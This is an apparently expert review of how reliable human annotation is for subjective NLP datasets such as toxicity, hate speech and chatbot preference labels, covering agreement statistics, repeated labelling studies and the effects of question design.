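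Unequal spacing seldom changes ranks much across a whole dataset. If raters use all five answers equally often, scoring the answers 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10 gives ratings that still correlate at 0.95 with scores of 1 to 5. A mean rating can also be useful even when raters disagree. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment by Neath and Surprenant on memory for words, in which average concreteness ratings predicted recall equally well whether or not raters had agreed about the word.

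Researchers dispute whether adding questions helps. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ordinal answers does not reduce the problem. This must be true if all the questions have the same thresholds, because the average of ten answers then has the same expected value as a single answer, so adding questions only estimates a spurious difference more precisely. Questions with thresholds at different points, like those in the Berkeley corpus, are more useful, because a comment at the top of one question's scale can still be in the middle of another's. When the same raters answer all the questions, a Rasch model ranks comments in the same order as their total scores and changes only the distances between them.

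Adding points to a single scale helps less. A scale from 0 to 100 reduces rounding, but raters whose opinions fall beyond either end must still answer 0 or 100.

*Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) objects that the usual ordinal models assume a normal distribution underlying the answers, which may be just as false as assuming equal steps. In the table of invented comments, S has a higher average opinion than P only because the normal curve places some very extreme opinions above the top threshold, which no rating can confirm. Taylor and colleagues tested other distributions in their simulations and found that the ordinal models still did better than plain means.

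Averaging ratings is least safe when the conclusion depends on the size of a difference. Suppose a new policy lowers the mean toxicity rating by 0.3 in one forum and by 0.1 in another. If most comments in the second forum already had the lowest rating, 1, the policy may have improved both forums equally, because those comments could become more polite without their ratings changing.

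## Reported agreement and studies that repeat the labelling

Most teams that publish a dataset of subjective ratings report how well their raters agreed in one round of labelling. A few researchers have repeated the labelling, either with the same raters some weeks later or with new raters. Their results show how closely the second set of labels matches the first.

### Agreement in published datasets

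The low coefficients that Wong and colleagues collected in 2021, such as 0.2 to 0.4 for toxicity, come from studies published between 2017 and 2019, and newer figures are not much higher.

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three fluent speakers of each of six languages label Reddit comments. The raters saw the thread around each comment, so missing context should have caused less disagreement than in Civil Comments. Fleiss' kappa for whether a comment might be toxic averaged 0.42. It was 0.32 in German and Dutch, 0.35 in English, 0.42 in Arabic, 0.53 in Spanish and 0.60 in Turkish. Experts labelled the English and Dutch comments and students labelled the rest, so expertise did not bring higher agreement here.

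Schouten and colleagues then asked why their English raters disagreed. They took 47 comments that all three raters had found toxic and compared the raters' answers to further questions about what each comment implied, such as who its target was. Depending on the question, the raters had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of the comments. After the raters corrected their own slips, and counting different answers as agreement if all three accepted them as equally correct, the figure was at least 72% for every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreements to different but reasonable readings of the comment. This is encouraging, but the raters were judging their own work, and people who have just discussed a disagreement may judge it generously.

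Agreement is also low on hate speech, as in the Berkeley corpus, and on the paired preferences that AI developers use to train reward models. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), researchers had several people relabel pairs of chatbot answers from an existing dataset with only one rater per pair, too few to calculate agreement. Alpha was 0.25, and the new raters chose the same answer as the original rater 59% of the time. In 2022, Bai and colleagues reported 63% agreement with their own raters.

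Two people who choose at random between two answers will match half the time, so a 59% match rate is only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the old and new raters came from the same pool, this rate also means that a single rater's choice goes against the pool's majority in at least 29% of pairs.

Low agreement on preferences could mean that people want different things from a chatbot, or that they have no settled preference and choose on the spot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers have assumed stable preferences without testing for them. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains chatbots with reward models. According to the paper, some labels express a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on how the task is set up, and some no preference at all, and developers have no tools yet to tell them apart.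 Collecting more choices would not help, because many people choosing on the spot can still produce a repeatable average.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The average agreement of 0.42 reported in 2026 may be higher than the 0.2 to 0.4 of earlier toxicity datasets only because of how the comments were chosen. Schouten and colleagues used a language model to pick threads that were likely to be toxic, and a majority of raters found 45% of the comments possibly toxic. In Civil Comments, 7.6% of comments are labelled toxic, meaning that at least half of their raters called them toxic. Suppose raters correctly label 82.5% of toxic comments and 82.5% of non-toxic ones, and make mistakes independently. Their kappa would be 0.42 in a collection that is 45% toxic and 0.17 in one that is 7.6% toxic.

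Agreement also depends on the question raters are asked. Schouten and colleagues asked whether a comment might be seen as toxic, polarising or otherwise negative, which is broader than asking whether it would make the rater leave. Researchers also use different agreement coefficients, and those who let raters choose several labels at once have to decide how much credit to give a partial match.

Wong and colleagues point out that an agreement coefficient depends on the rarity of the label, the difficulty of the items, the clarity of the guidelines and the skill of the raters. In one of their collections, kappa was 0.60 for "love" and 0.12 for "awe", although the raters, videos and instructions were the same. Awe may just be rarer or harder to see, so the gap does not show that the raters did worse work on it. They recommend interpreting a low value by labelling the same items again with one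 thing changed, such as the raters.

### Asking the same raters again

The simplest way to repeat a labelling study is to have the same raters label the same items again at a later date. The review in *Consistency is Key*, mentioned earlier, found 56 papers with test-retest results among more than 80,000 in computational linguistics. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation, and only one was about abusive language. Fifteen did not give enough detail to work out the interval between ratings. Most of the others repeated items within the same session, when raters may remember their first answers. Two varied the interval, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, and in both the raters became less consistent as the interval grew.

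The team behind the review then ran an experiment in which crowd workers labelled the same items twice, two weeks apart. It used 50 items from each of four published datasets, all items on which the original raters had disagreed. Workers judged whether a message was offensive and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, which are usually considered subjective tasks. They also judged whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) and whether a phrase refers to something (anaphora), which are usually considered objective tasks. Thirty crowd workers in the US started, and 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks.

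| Task | Agreement with another rater | Agreement with own earlier answer | Kappa with another rater | Kappa with own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Overall, raters repeated their own answer 74.2% of the time. Some of this inconsistency arose because all the items were contested. Raters would probably be more consistent on an ordinary sample, and the near-zero kappas between raters are largely a result of selecting contested items. However, nearly half of the workers dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more careful.

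An earlier experiment had a similar result for hate speech. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) compared labels over time and across English and German. Raters agreed with themselves 74.5% of the time on average, over a comparable interval. The researchers expected raters to be less consistent when the language changed, because psychologists have found that offensive phrases seem weaker in a second language, but they did not find this.

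### Telling opinion from carelessness

Self-agreement is more useful when compared with agreement between raters. If raters differ only through random error, the two figures are equal, so any gap between them measures stable differences between people.

In the two-week experiment, two raters disagreed about whether a message was offensive 31.7% of the time, and raters contradicted their own earlier answers 25.6% of the time. Individual inconsistency could therefore account for about four fifths of the disagreement between raters, while about one fifth reflects stable differences between them. The stable share was smaller for sentiment and anaphora and largest for entailment, at about a third. The researchers expected opinion to matter more on the social tasks than on the linguistic ones, but their data do not support this.

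This calculation can exaggerate the role of opinion, because raters who remember their earlier answers look more consistent than they are. It can also overstate noise by counting real changes of mind as inconsistency.

Attentive raters can also be inconsistent, since someone who finds a comment borderline may call it offensive one week and not the next. Careless raters should contradict themselves on clear items as well as borderline ones, but this experiment had no clear items to check. Self-agreement ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5% across the 16 raters, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, compared with about 3 points expected from chance alone with 200 items per rater. The inconsistency was spread across all the raters rather than caused by a few clicking at random, which suggests that the items were hard.

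*Consistency is Key* proposes to sort items by the same logic:

| | Raters disagree with each other | Raters agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Raters repeat their own answers | Subjective item | Straightforward item |
| Raters contradict their own answers | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work | Systematic error, or a shift in values |

The researchers tested this scheme by asking two colleagues to read the items and label each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The colleagues agreed poorly, with kappas from 0.02 for anaphora to 0.47 for entailment, and the categories they settled on did not predict where items fell in the scheme. The researchers concluded that they had failed to validate it. The small sample may partly explain this failure. When 16 people answer a question twice, the share who repeat their answer has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so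 many items could land in the wrong cell by chance. Comparing self-agreement with agreement between raters seems sound for a whole dataset, but for single items it would need far more raters.

Asking raters how sure they are is cheaper than having them rate the same texts twice, but it may not show how reliable their ratings are. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) collected confidence ratings along with scores for how subjective a text is. Raters' confidence had almost no relation to how far apart their scores were, with a correlation of −0.09.

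### When two raters agree more with each other than with themselves

Gailit and colleagues also repeated part of their labelling. Three raters first scored 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective), and correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.53 to 0.63. Four months later, two of the three scored 250 of the texts again. Surprisingly, their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own earlier scores (0.58 and 0.42).

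If the raters' views had stayed the same and only random error had varied, this could happen only by chance. By the same reasoning as Spearman's correction for attenuation, two raters can correlate at no more than the square root of the product of their self-correlations. Here that limit is $\sqrt{0.579\times0.419}$, or 0.49.

The likely explanation is that Gailit and colleagues picked 220 of the 250 texts because one rater's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Some of those scores must have been flukes, where a rater misread a text or judged it in an unusual mood. Flukes seldom recur, so the new scores moved closer together, while every comparison with the old scores still included the flukes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The same two raters' scores had correlated at 0.63 over all 1,000 texts in the first round, so 0.68 is roughly their normal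 level of agreement and not a sign that they had improved.

Even so, the result suggests that many of the extreme disagreements were temporary. If the two raters had held firmly opposed ideas of what makes a text subjective, they would have been as far apart in the second round as in the first. One possible source of instability came up in the interviews, where one rater felt that, after several subjective texts in a row, they had started to look for signs of objectivity and scored the next text lower. Both raters recognised some of the texts but could not remember their earlier scores. This design cannot give a fair estimate of self-agreement, though a random sample of texts would have done so.

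### Raters who learn on the job

Raters may also give different answers later because they have become better at the task. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, tested this with 25 people: psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. They read AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the person used. Each rater labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again.

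The raters marked almost the same number of techniques in both rounds, 1,821 and 1,816, but they kept only 65% of the original labels on average. Labels were more stable for techniques with a clear behavioural sign. Raters kept about 75% of their labels for "door-in-the-face", where someone makes an outrageous request so that the real one seems modest, but only 41% for "liking". Alpha between a rater's first and second labels averaged 0.44, while alpha between raters was 0.32 in the first round and 0.33 in the second.

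Markiewicz and colleagues see signs of learning in these changes. Raters worked faster and felt more confident in the second round, and experts in particular listed more of the possible consequences of giving in. Language models that learned from the second-round labels also did slightly better. With 30 example dialogues, for instance, a model's overlap with the raters' labels rose from 0.521 to 0.536.

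The evidence that the labels improved is weaker. If raters were all learning the same definitions, their agreement should have risen, but the increase from 0.32 to 0.33 was not statistically significant. Agreement rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among the others. The researchers held a session to answer raters' questions after the first 30 dialogues, and they tested the models on dialogues that the same raters labelled after that session. The second-round labels may therefore have worked better because the raters had by then settled into the habits reflected in the test labels, and not necessarily because the labels were more correct.

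Learning is a problem for any test-retest study, because raters who learn between rounds change their ratings and so look inconsistent. A third round would help distinguish learning from carelessness. Raters who are still learning should change their ratings less between the second and third rounds than between the first and second, while careless raters should change theirs just as much.

Even people with long experience of a set of categories can apply them inconsistently. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven functions the expert had invented, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times, from five weeks to ten months apart. Kappa between attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. One reader is too few to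 generalise from, but unfamiliarity with the categories cannot explain this reader's inconsistency.

### Comparing one group of raters with another

A classifier's developer usually needs to know whether other people would have given the same labels, which self-agreement cannot show. Wong and colleagues propose a measure for this called cross-replication reliability. It compares two collections of ratings, $X$ and $Y$, of the same items:

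$$\kappa_x = 1-\frac{d_o(X,Y)}{d_e(X,Y)}$$

The formula has the same form as Krippendorff's alpha, but each pair of ratings has one from $X$ and one from $Y$. The observed disagreement, $d_o$, is the average distance between paired ratings of the same item. The expected disagreement, $d_e$, is the average distance between paired ratings whether or not they rate the same item. Wong and colleagues based the measure on Cohen's kappa because it allows for the two groups using a label at different rates.

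A low $\kappa_x$ can mean that the groups see the items differently, or just that raters in each group disagree among themselves. The normalised form separates these by dividing by the inter-rater reliability (IRR) within each group:

$$\text{normalised } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{\text{IRR}_X}\,\sqrt{\text{IRR}_Y}}$$

The normalised value is the correction for attenuation with $\kappa_x$ in place of a correlation. It estimates how well the groups' average ratings would correlate if each group were very large. If reliability is 0.3 both within each group and between them, the normalised value is 1, because raters are as likely to agree with someone from the other group as with someone from their own. If reliability is 0.3 within each group but 0.15 between them, the value is 0.5.

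### Facial expressions in three cities

Wong and colleagues applied these measures to nearly four million judgements of facial expressions by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. Raters watched short videos of faces and ticked whichever of 30 expressions they saw, or "unsure". Each box counts as one judgement, ticked or not, so the four million come from about 127,000 viewings of 38,499 videos. No video had more than two raters per city.

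The table gives Cohen's kappa within each city and $\kappa_x$ between cities, with the normalised value in brackets.

| Label | Mexico City | Budapest | Kuala Lumpur | Mexico City and Budapest | Budapest and Kuala Lumpur | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.47 (0.91) | 0.50 (0.85) | 0.49 (0.85) |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.48 (0.80) | 0.60 (0.96) |
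| Contentment | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.27 (0.85) | −0.01 (−0.04) | −0.03 (−0.06) |
| Contemplation | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.07 (0.90) | 0.04 (0.14) | 0.04 (0.19) |
| Awe | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.08 (0.69) | 0.06 (0.28) | 0.04 (0.21) |

For sadness, a rater in Mexico City agreed almost as well with a rater in Budapest (0.47) as with another in Mexico City (0.51). A team would therefore have got much the same sadness labels from either city.

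For contentment, by contrast, raters in Mexico City agreed with one another fairly well (0.45) and raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed more closely (0.64), but agreement between the two cities was no better than chance (−0.03). Each group had a consistent idea of contentment but saw it in different faces. A team working in only one of the cities would have reported a respectable kappa and had no way of detecting the disagreement between them.

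Kuala Lumpur had the highest kappa of the three cities on all 31 labels, which by the usual standard makes its data the best. Yet on contemplation, where its kappa was 0.75, its ratings showed almost no agreement with those from the other cities. Wong and colleagues warn that unusually high agreement can come from raters who are very alike, from collusion or from oversimplified guidelines. The data do not show which of these, if any, applied in Kuala Lumpur. Raters there may also have seen the faces the same way as raters elsewhere but understood the word "contemplation" differently.

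The normalised value takes account of low agreement within cities, but it is fragile when that agreement is close to zero, because the formula then divides by a tiny number. Agreement between Mexico City and Budapest on awe was only 0.08, but raters within each city agreed hardly more than that, so the normalised value is a fairly high 0.69. For shame, kappa was 0.02 in Mexico City, and the normalised values with Budapest and Kuala Lumpur came out at 2.15 and 2.31, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. Seven of the 93 normalised values are above 1. Wong and colleagues did not calculate confidence intervals, so the 0.90 for contemplation between Mexico City and Budapest may be no more trustworthy than those seven.

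Only six of the 31 labels (anger, boredom, desire, sadness, surprise and triumph) have a normalised value of at least 0.8 for every pair of cities, and the lowest value for love is just under 0.8.

Wong and colleagues attribute the differences between cities entirely to the raters, because the videos, platform and form were the same. But they report that raters in Kuala Lumpur labelled 13,422 videos and those in Budapest 27,666, so some of the difference could come from the videos, unless the figures within each city cover only shared videos. Different videos would not explain the result for contentment, since $\kappa_x$ compares ratings of the same video.

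More seriously, the design includes no record of what the people in the videos felt, so it cannot show which city's raters were right about contentment. It also has no repeat ratings by the same person, so the kappa of 0.05 for contemplation in Mexico City could come from inattentive raters or from raters with settled but different ideas of what a thoughtful face looks like.

Other teams can use the method without relabelling everything. Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted raters, such as experts, label a random subset of items, then calculating the normalised value between those raters and the crowd. At least two trusted raters have to label each item in the subset, because the formula uses the agreement among them.

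### Nine datasets collected several times

Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, looked for published datasets that researchers had collected more than once. They found only a handful of tasks, which gave them nine datasets, each collected three to five times.

Five of the nine concern news videos. Raters watched a clip and ticked the people, places, events or organisations relevant to it, with 15 raters per clip and three rounds at least three months apart. Individual raters agreed poorly with each other, with alpha between 0.25 and 0.44. But the share of raters who ticked each item was very stable between rounds, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.91.

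Inel and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is intrinsic to a subjective task. The figures don't establish this, because averaging would produce the same stability whatever the cause of the disagreement, including careless rating. For organisations, alpha averaged about 0.28 over the three rounds. The Spearman–Brown formula then predicts a reliability of 0.85 for the mean of 15 raters, and the observed correlations were 0.85 to 0.87. Some raters took part in more than one round, so comparing their answers across rounds might have shown the cause, but Inel and colleagues don't report self-agreement.

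Inel and colleagues contrast these stable results with the ratings of facial expressions, for which they analysed a fourth group of raters, from various countries. Agreement within this group was 0.13, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 in the three single-city groups. The share of raters who saw each emotion also correlated poorly between groups, and most poorly between the international group and the others. They conclude that the disagreement comes from the raters' diversity, and advise collecting separate ratings from groups with similar backgrounds.

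The contrast arises partly because each news clip had 15 raters per round, while each face had two per group. If alpha is 0.25, the mean of 15 ratings has a reliability of 0.83 and the mean of two has 0.40. Even a perfect replication of the facial ratings would therefore have produced weak correlations. The contentment evidence is stronger because $\kappa_x$ compares single ratings and so doesn't depend on how many raters each video had.

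Two of the datasets show how much agreement can vary between near-identical runs of the same task. In one, at least 68 crowd workers sorted 20 product reviews by whether they complained about size, fit or neither. In the other, a similar number sorted 20 tweets about disasters into nine categories. The researchers ran each task five times, a week apart, on the same platform and with new workers each time.

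| Task | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews, alpha | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Disaster tweets, alpha | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

For the product reviews, alpha was twice as high in the first week as in the fourth. With so many workers each time, the gap is probably too large to be chance. The fourth week's workers were also less accurate against reference answers, though not significantly. A team that ran the task once could have reported either value. The majority answers still matched well from week to week in both tasks, so the labels were more stable than alpha.

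In eight of the nine datasets, the rounds drew on broadly similar raters, so their stability is no guide to other populations.

The last dataset is WordSim-353, the set of word pairs that Wong and Paritosh used to check the Spearman–Brown formula. Average scores from the two recent rounds on a crowd platform correlated at 0.95, and each correlated at 0.84 to 0.87 with the original scores from about 20 years earlier. A few pairs changed greatly. The original raters scored "Maradona" and "football" as closely related, and also "Arafat" and "peace", but the later raters gave both pairs very low scores. Maradona, the footballer, and Arafat, the Palestinian leader, had probably become less familiar to crowd workers by then. But the later rounds also used a different platform and different people, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to time.

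## Experiments that change the question

Repeating a labelling task with the same question cannot show how much the question itself affects the answers. Survey researchers measure this by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) mention the classic example that people answer differently depending on whether they are asked if the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television or "allow" them. Wording affects answers about opinions more than answers about facts, so labels for hate speech or toxicity should be especially sensitive to it. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argue that survey methods could improve training data but that few AI researchers have learned them.

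### Asking for a rule or for an opinion

Telling raters whose standard to apply can greatly change how much they agree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to answer "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" A control group answered the second question with only a short definition.

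| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Base rates do not explain the jump in kappa, because the agreement expected by chance was between 0.67 and 0.71 in all three groups when calculated from these figures.

The short definition made no difference. Raters who had it disagreed about much the same posts as raters who gave their own view, and Röttger and colleagues conclude that the raters with the definition fell back on their own judgement. Many crowd tasks offer raters little more guidance. Civil Comments, for example, gives a one-sentence description of each level of toxicity.

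Detailed guidelines raise agreement by replacing the construct with a narrower one. Suppose they define a post as hateful only if it attacks people for a characteristic such as race, religion or disability. The comment "only a fool would believe the mayor" is then not hateful, because it insults people for an opinion. Raters should answer "no" whether they find the comment vile or funny. Their labels now reliably record whether it breaks the rule, but no longer record how they reacted to it.

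Labelling by written rules is the right choice when someone has to enforce a rule. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examines how Twitter enforced its own ban on hateful conduct, so three native speakers labelled each tweet using a scheme based on the policy in force at the time. Their personal views of what is hateful would have been irrelevant. Written rules also let outsiders see which standard a dataset uses and object to it. But such labels can go out of date when the policy changes.

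Giving raters a labelling rule is the wrong choice for a developer who wants to know how people react to a comment. In that case, low agreement partly reflects real differences in their reactions. Measuring the spread of opinion takes many raters, however, and Röttger and colleagues cite a study that used 641 for 15 texts. They are most critical of datasets whose creators never chose between applying a rule and surveying opinion, because the labels then represent neither a consistent standard nor a usable survey.

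Raw agreement can be high even when raters are not applying a rule well. For *HateDay* (2024), 36 raters, three for each language or country, followed strict guidelines to sort random tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. All three raters agreed on 93.4% of tweets, which looks like the result Röttger and colleagues got with detailed guidelines. But most random tweets are presumably neutral, and if each rater had labelled a random 95% of tweets neutral, all three would still have agreed on about 86%.

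Practice and context seem to help less than detailed rules, judging by two 2026 studies (Markiewicz et al.; Schouten et al.), though neither was a randomised comparison.

### Screen layout and order

Labels can also shift when the screen design changes but the definitions stay the same. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 US raters to five screen designs. All raters read a tutorial with definitions and examples, then labelled up to 50 tweets each for hate speech and for offensive language. Each design used the same 3,000 tweets, with three raters per tweet.

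| Screen design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

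Raters who began by judging all their tweets for hate speech applied that label a quarter more often than raters who saw both questions on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common design, because it takes the fewest clicks. Raters using it may tick one box and move on when two apply, much as survey respondents often settle for a good enough answer. When raters labelled in two separate rounds, they applied each label to fewer tweets if its round came second, perhaps because they were tired by then.

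Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Kern and colleagues report a significant effect of order on hate speech labels in the designs with two screens per tweet (29.6% against 28.2%). With about 9,000 answers per design, that gap is about two standard errors if every answer is independent. Answers from the same rater are not independent, so the true standard error is probably larger.

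An earlier experiment by members of the same team, reported in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), gave a partly different result. Each rater labelled 20 tweets. Raters labelled 40.0% of tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen, more than with two screens (35.4% and 33.8%). In the later experiment, the single screen produced the fewest offensive labels. In both experiments, raters found more hate speech when that question came first (46.6% against 39.3% in the earlier one). Layout clearly affects labels, but a team could not use these results to predict whether a new layout would raise or lower its rates.

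Item order also affects ratings. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reviews evidence that raters judge a tweet less hateful when it follows a more hateful one, much as one of the Estonian raters described. Raters also became slightly less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as the task went on. Giving each rater a different random order spreads these effects across the items. If every rater sees the same order, each tweet always follows the same neighbour, which can bias its label.

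Random order does not keep a rater's overall rate steady. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, two raters marked which examples were annoying. One rater marked 5.6% of the items from 2026 as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another batch labelled on a different day, although the rate was flat within each batch. Because the items came in random order, comparisons between types of item are safer than the rates themselves.

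In a newer experiment that Beck reports, raters checked labels that they believed an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if they also had to supply the right value. The task had right and wrong answers, unlike subjective ratings, but the result supports the older finding that people avoid whichever answer takes more work.

### The question as a source of variance

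Generalizability theory can treat the form of the question as another source of variance, alongside items, raters and occasions. Suppose $k$ raters all answer the same form. The variance of the items' mean ratings is then

$$\sigma^2_i+\sigma^2_{iq}+\frac{\sigma^2_e}{k}$$

where $\sigma^2_i$ is the variance between items that every form would pick up, $\sigma^2_{iq}$ is the part specific to this form, and $\sigma^2_e$ covers everything that differs between raters. More raters shrink only the last term. An agreement coefficient counts $\sigma^2_{iq}$ as real variance between items, because raters who share a question also share its effect. A form that raises every item's rating by the same amount leaves no trace in the formula at all.

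For example, if $\sigma^2_i$ is 0.25, $\sigma^2_{iq}$ is 0.05 and $\sigma^2_e$ is 0.70, one rater has a reliability of 0.30. The mean of ten raters would correlate at 0.81 with the mean of ten new raters who answered the same form, but at only 0.68 with the mean of ten who answered a different form. With unlimited raters, the correlations would be 1 for the same form and 0.83 for different forms. A team that always used one form would see only the same-form correlations.

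Estimating $\sigma^2_{iq}$ requires at least two groups of raters per form, to separate chance differences between groups from differences between forms. Kern and colleagues had one group per design. Majority labels from different designs agreed with an alpha of 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language, but two groups of three raters using the same design would also disagree often. The differences between pairs of designs are more informative than the level of agreement. On offensive language, the single-screen design agreed with the others at 0.63 to 0.66, while the others agreed among themselves at 0.70 to 0.74. If layout had no effect, all pairs should have agreed about equally.

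The difference also appeared in classifiers trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, separately on the labels from each design. For offensive language, the four models trained on multi-screen labels made very similar predictions, with an alpha of 0.86 to 0.90. The model trained on single-screen labels agreed with them less, with an alpha of only 0.68 to 0.75. Training averages out much of the noise from individual raters, but it doesn't remove the effect of a layout they all share.

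Accuracy differed only modestly between designs. On test labels pooled from all five designs, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on items with the label and on items without it) ranged from 0.77 to 0.80 for offensive language and from 0.68 to 0.70 for hate speech. Models did no better on test labels from the design they were trained on than on labels from other designs. A developer would therefore be unlikely to notice the layout's effect from an accuracy score.

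### Scores against paired choices

Changing the response format alters the task more than changing the layout does. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave each of seven tasks to 100 crowd workers and randomly assigned each worker to one of two versions. Workers either scored each item with a number or saw pairs of items and chose the one with more of the quality being judged. To compare the two versions, Shah and colleagues converted the scores into choices by checking which of two consecutive items scored higher, and counted ties as half an error.

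| Task | Error, choosing | Error, scoring | Time, choosing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
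| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

Choosing produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. The largest gains were on questions with a correct answer, such as the distance between two cities. The gains were only two and five percentage points for taglines and search results, the two tasks closest to toxicity ratings. Those tasks have no correct answers, so "error" there means how often workers contradicted one another.

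The result is still surprising, because scores contain more information than choices and can be converted into choices afterwards. To explain it, Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two items by first scoring each one in their heads. By contrast, O'Neill, Delany and Mac Namee (2017), in *Rating by Ranking*, changed only the analysis. They replaced each rater's existing scores for jokes, films, video clips and emotional speech with ranks. Alpha rose in all four datasets, but only slightly, for example from 0.21 to 0.30 for films and from 0.20 to 0.23 for speech. Ranking removes constant differences in severity between raters, whichever question produced the ratings. The advantage that Shah and colleagues measured remained after they had reduced the scores to an order, so it must come from asking for choices instead of scores.

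Each choice still provides less information than a number, so choices are better only if they are sufficiently less noisy. Shah and colleagues tried to work out how much less. With $n$ answers about $d$ items, the smallest worst-case squared error per item is $d\sigma_c^2/n$ for scores, where $\sigma_c$ is the noise in a score. For choices with noise $\sigma_o$, it lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

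Here $\kappa$ is a number, at most 0.25, that gets smaller as the items differ more relative to the noise, and is not an agreement coefficient. Both errors shrink at the same rate as answers accumulate, but the two limits are at least 400,000-fold apart, too far to settle the choice of format for a real project. Shah and colleagues recommend a pilot that measures both kinds of noise on items with known answers. Toxicity has no such items, so a team can only check which format gives more repeatable results.

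### Best-worst choices

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compares two ways of collecting sentiment ratings. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases are. In one task, they rated each term from −4 to 4, with 20 ratings per term. In the other, they saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative, and these two choices determine five of the six pairwise comparisons. A term's score in this second task is the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative. Workers gave the same total number of answers in both tasks.

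Kiritchenko and Mohammad then split each set of answers into random halves and correlated the scores from the two halves. The table gives these split-half reliabilities and the correlation between the final scores from the two formats. The last column estimates how high that correlation could be if both formats measured the same thing. It was calculated for this report from the reliabilities, using the Spearman–Brown and attenuation formulas.

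| Terms | Number | Best-worst reliability | Rating reliability | Correlation between formats | Highest expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Phrases with a modal verb, such as "might" | 418 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Phrases with a negation | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Positive phrases with a negation | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 | −0.05 | 0.51 |

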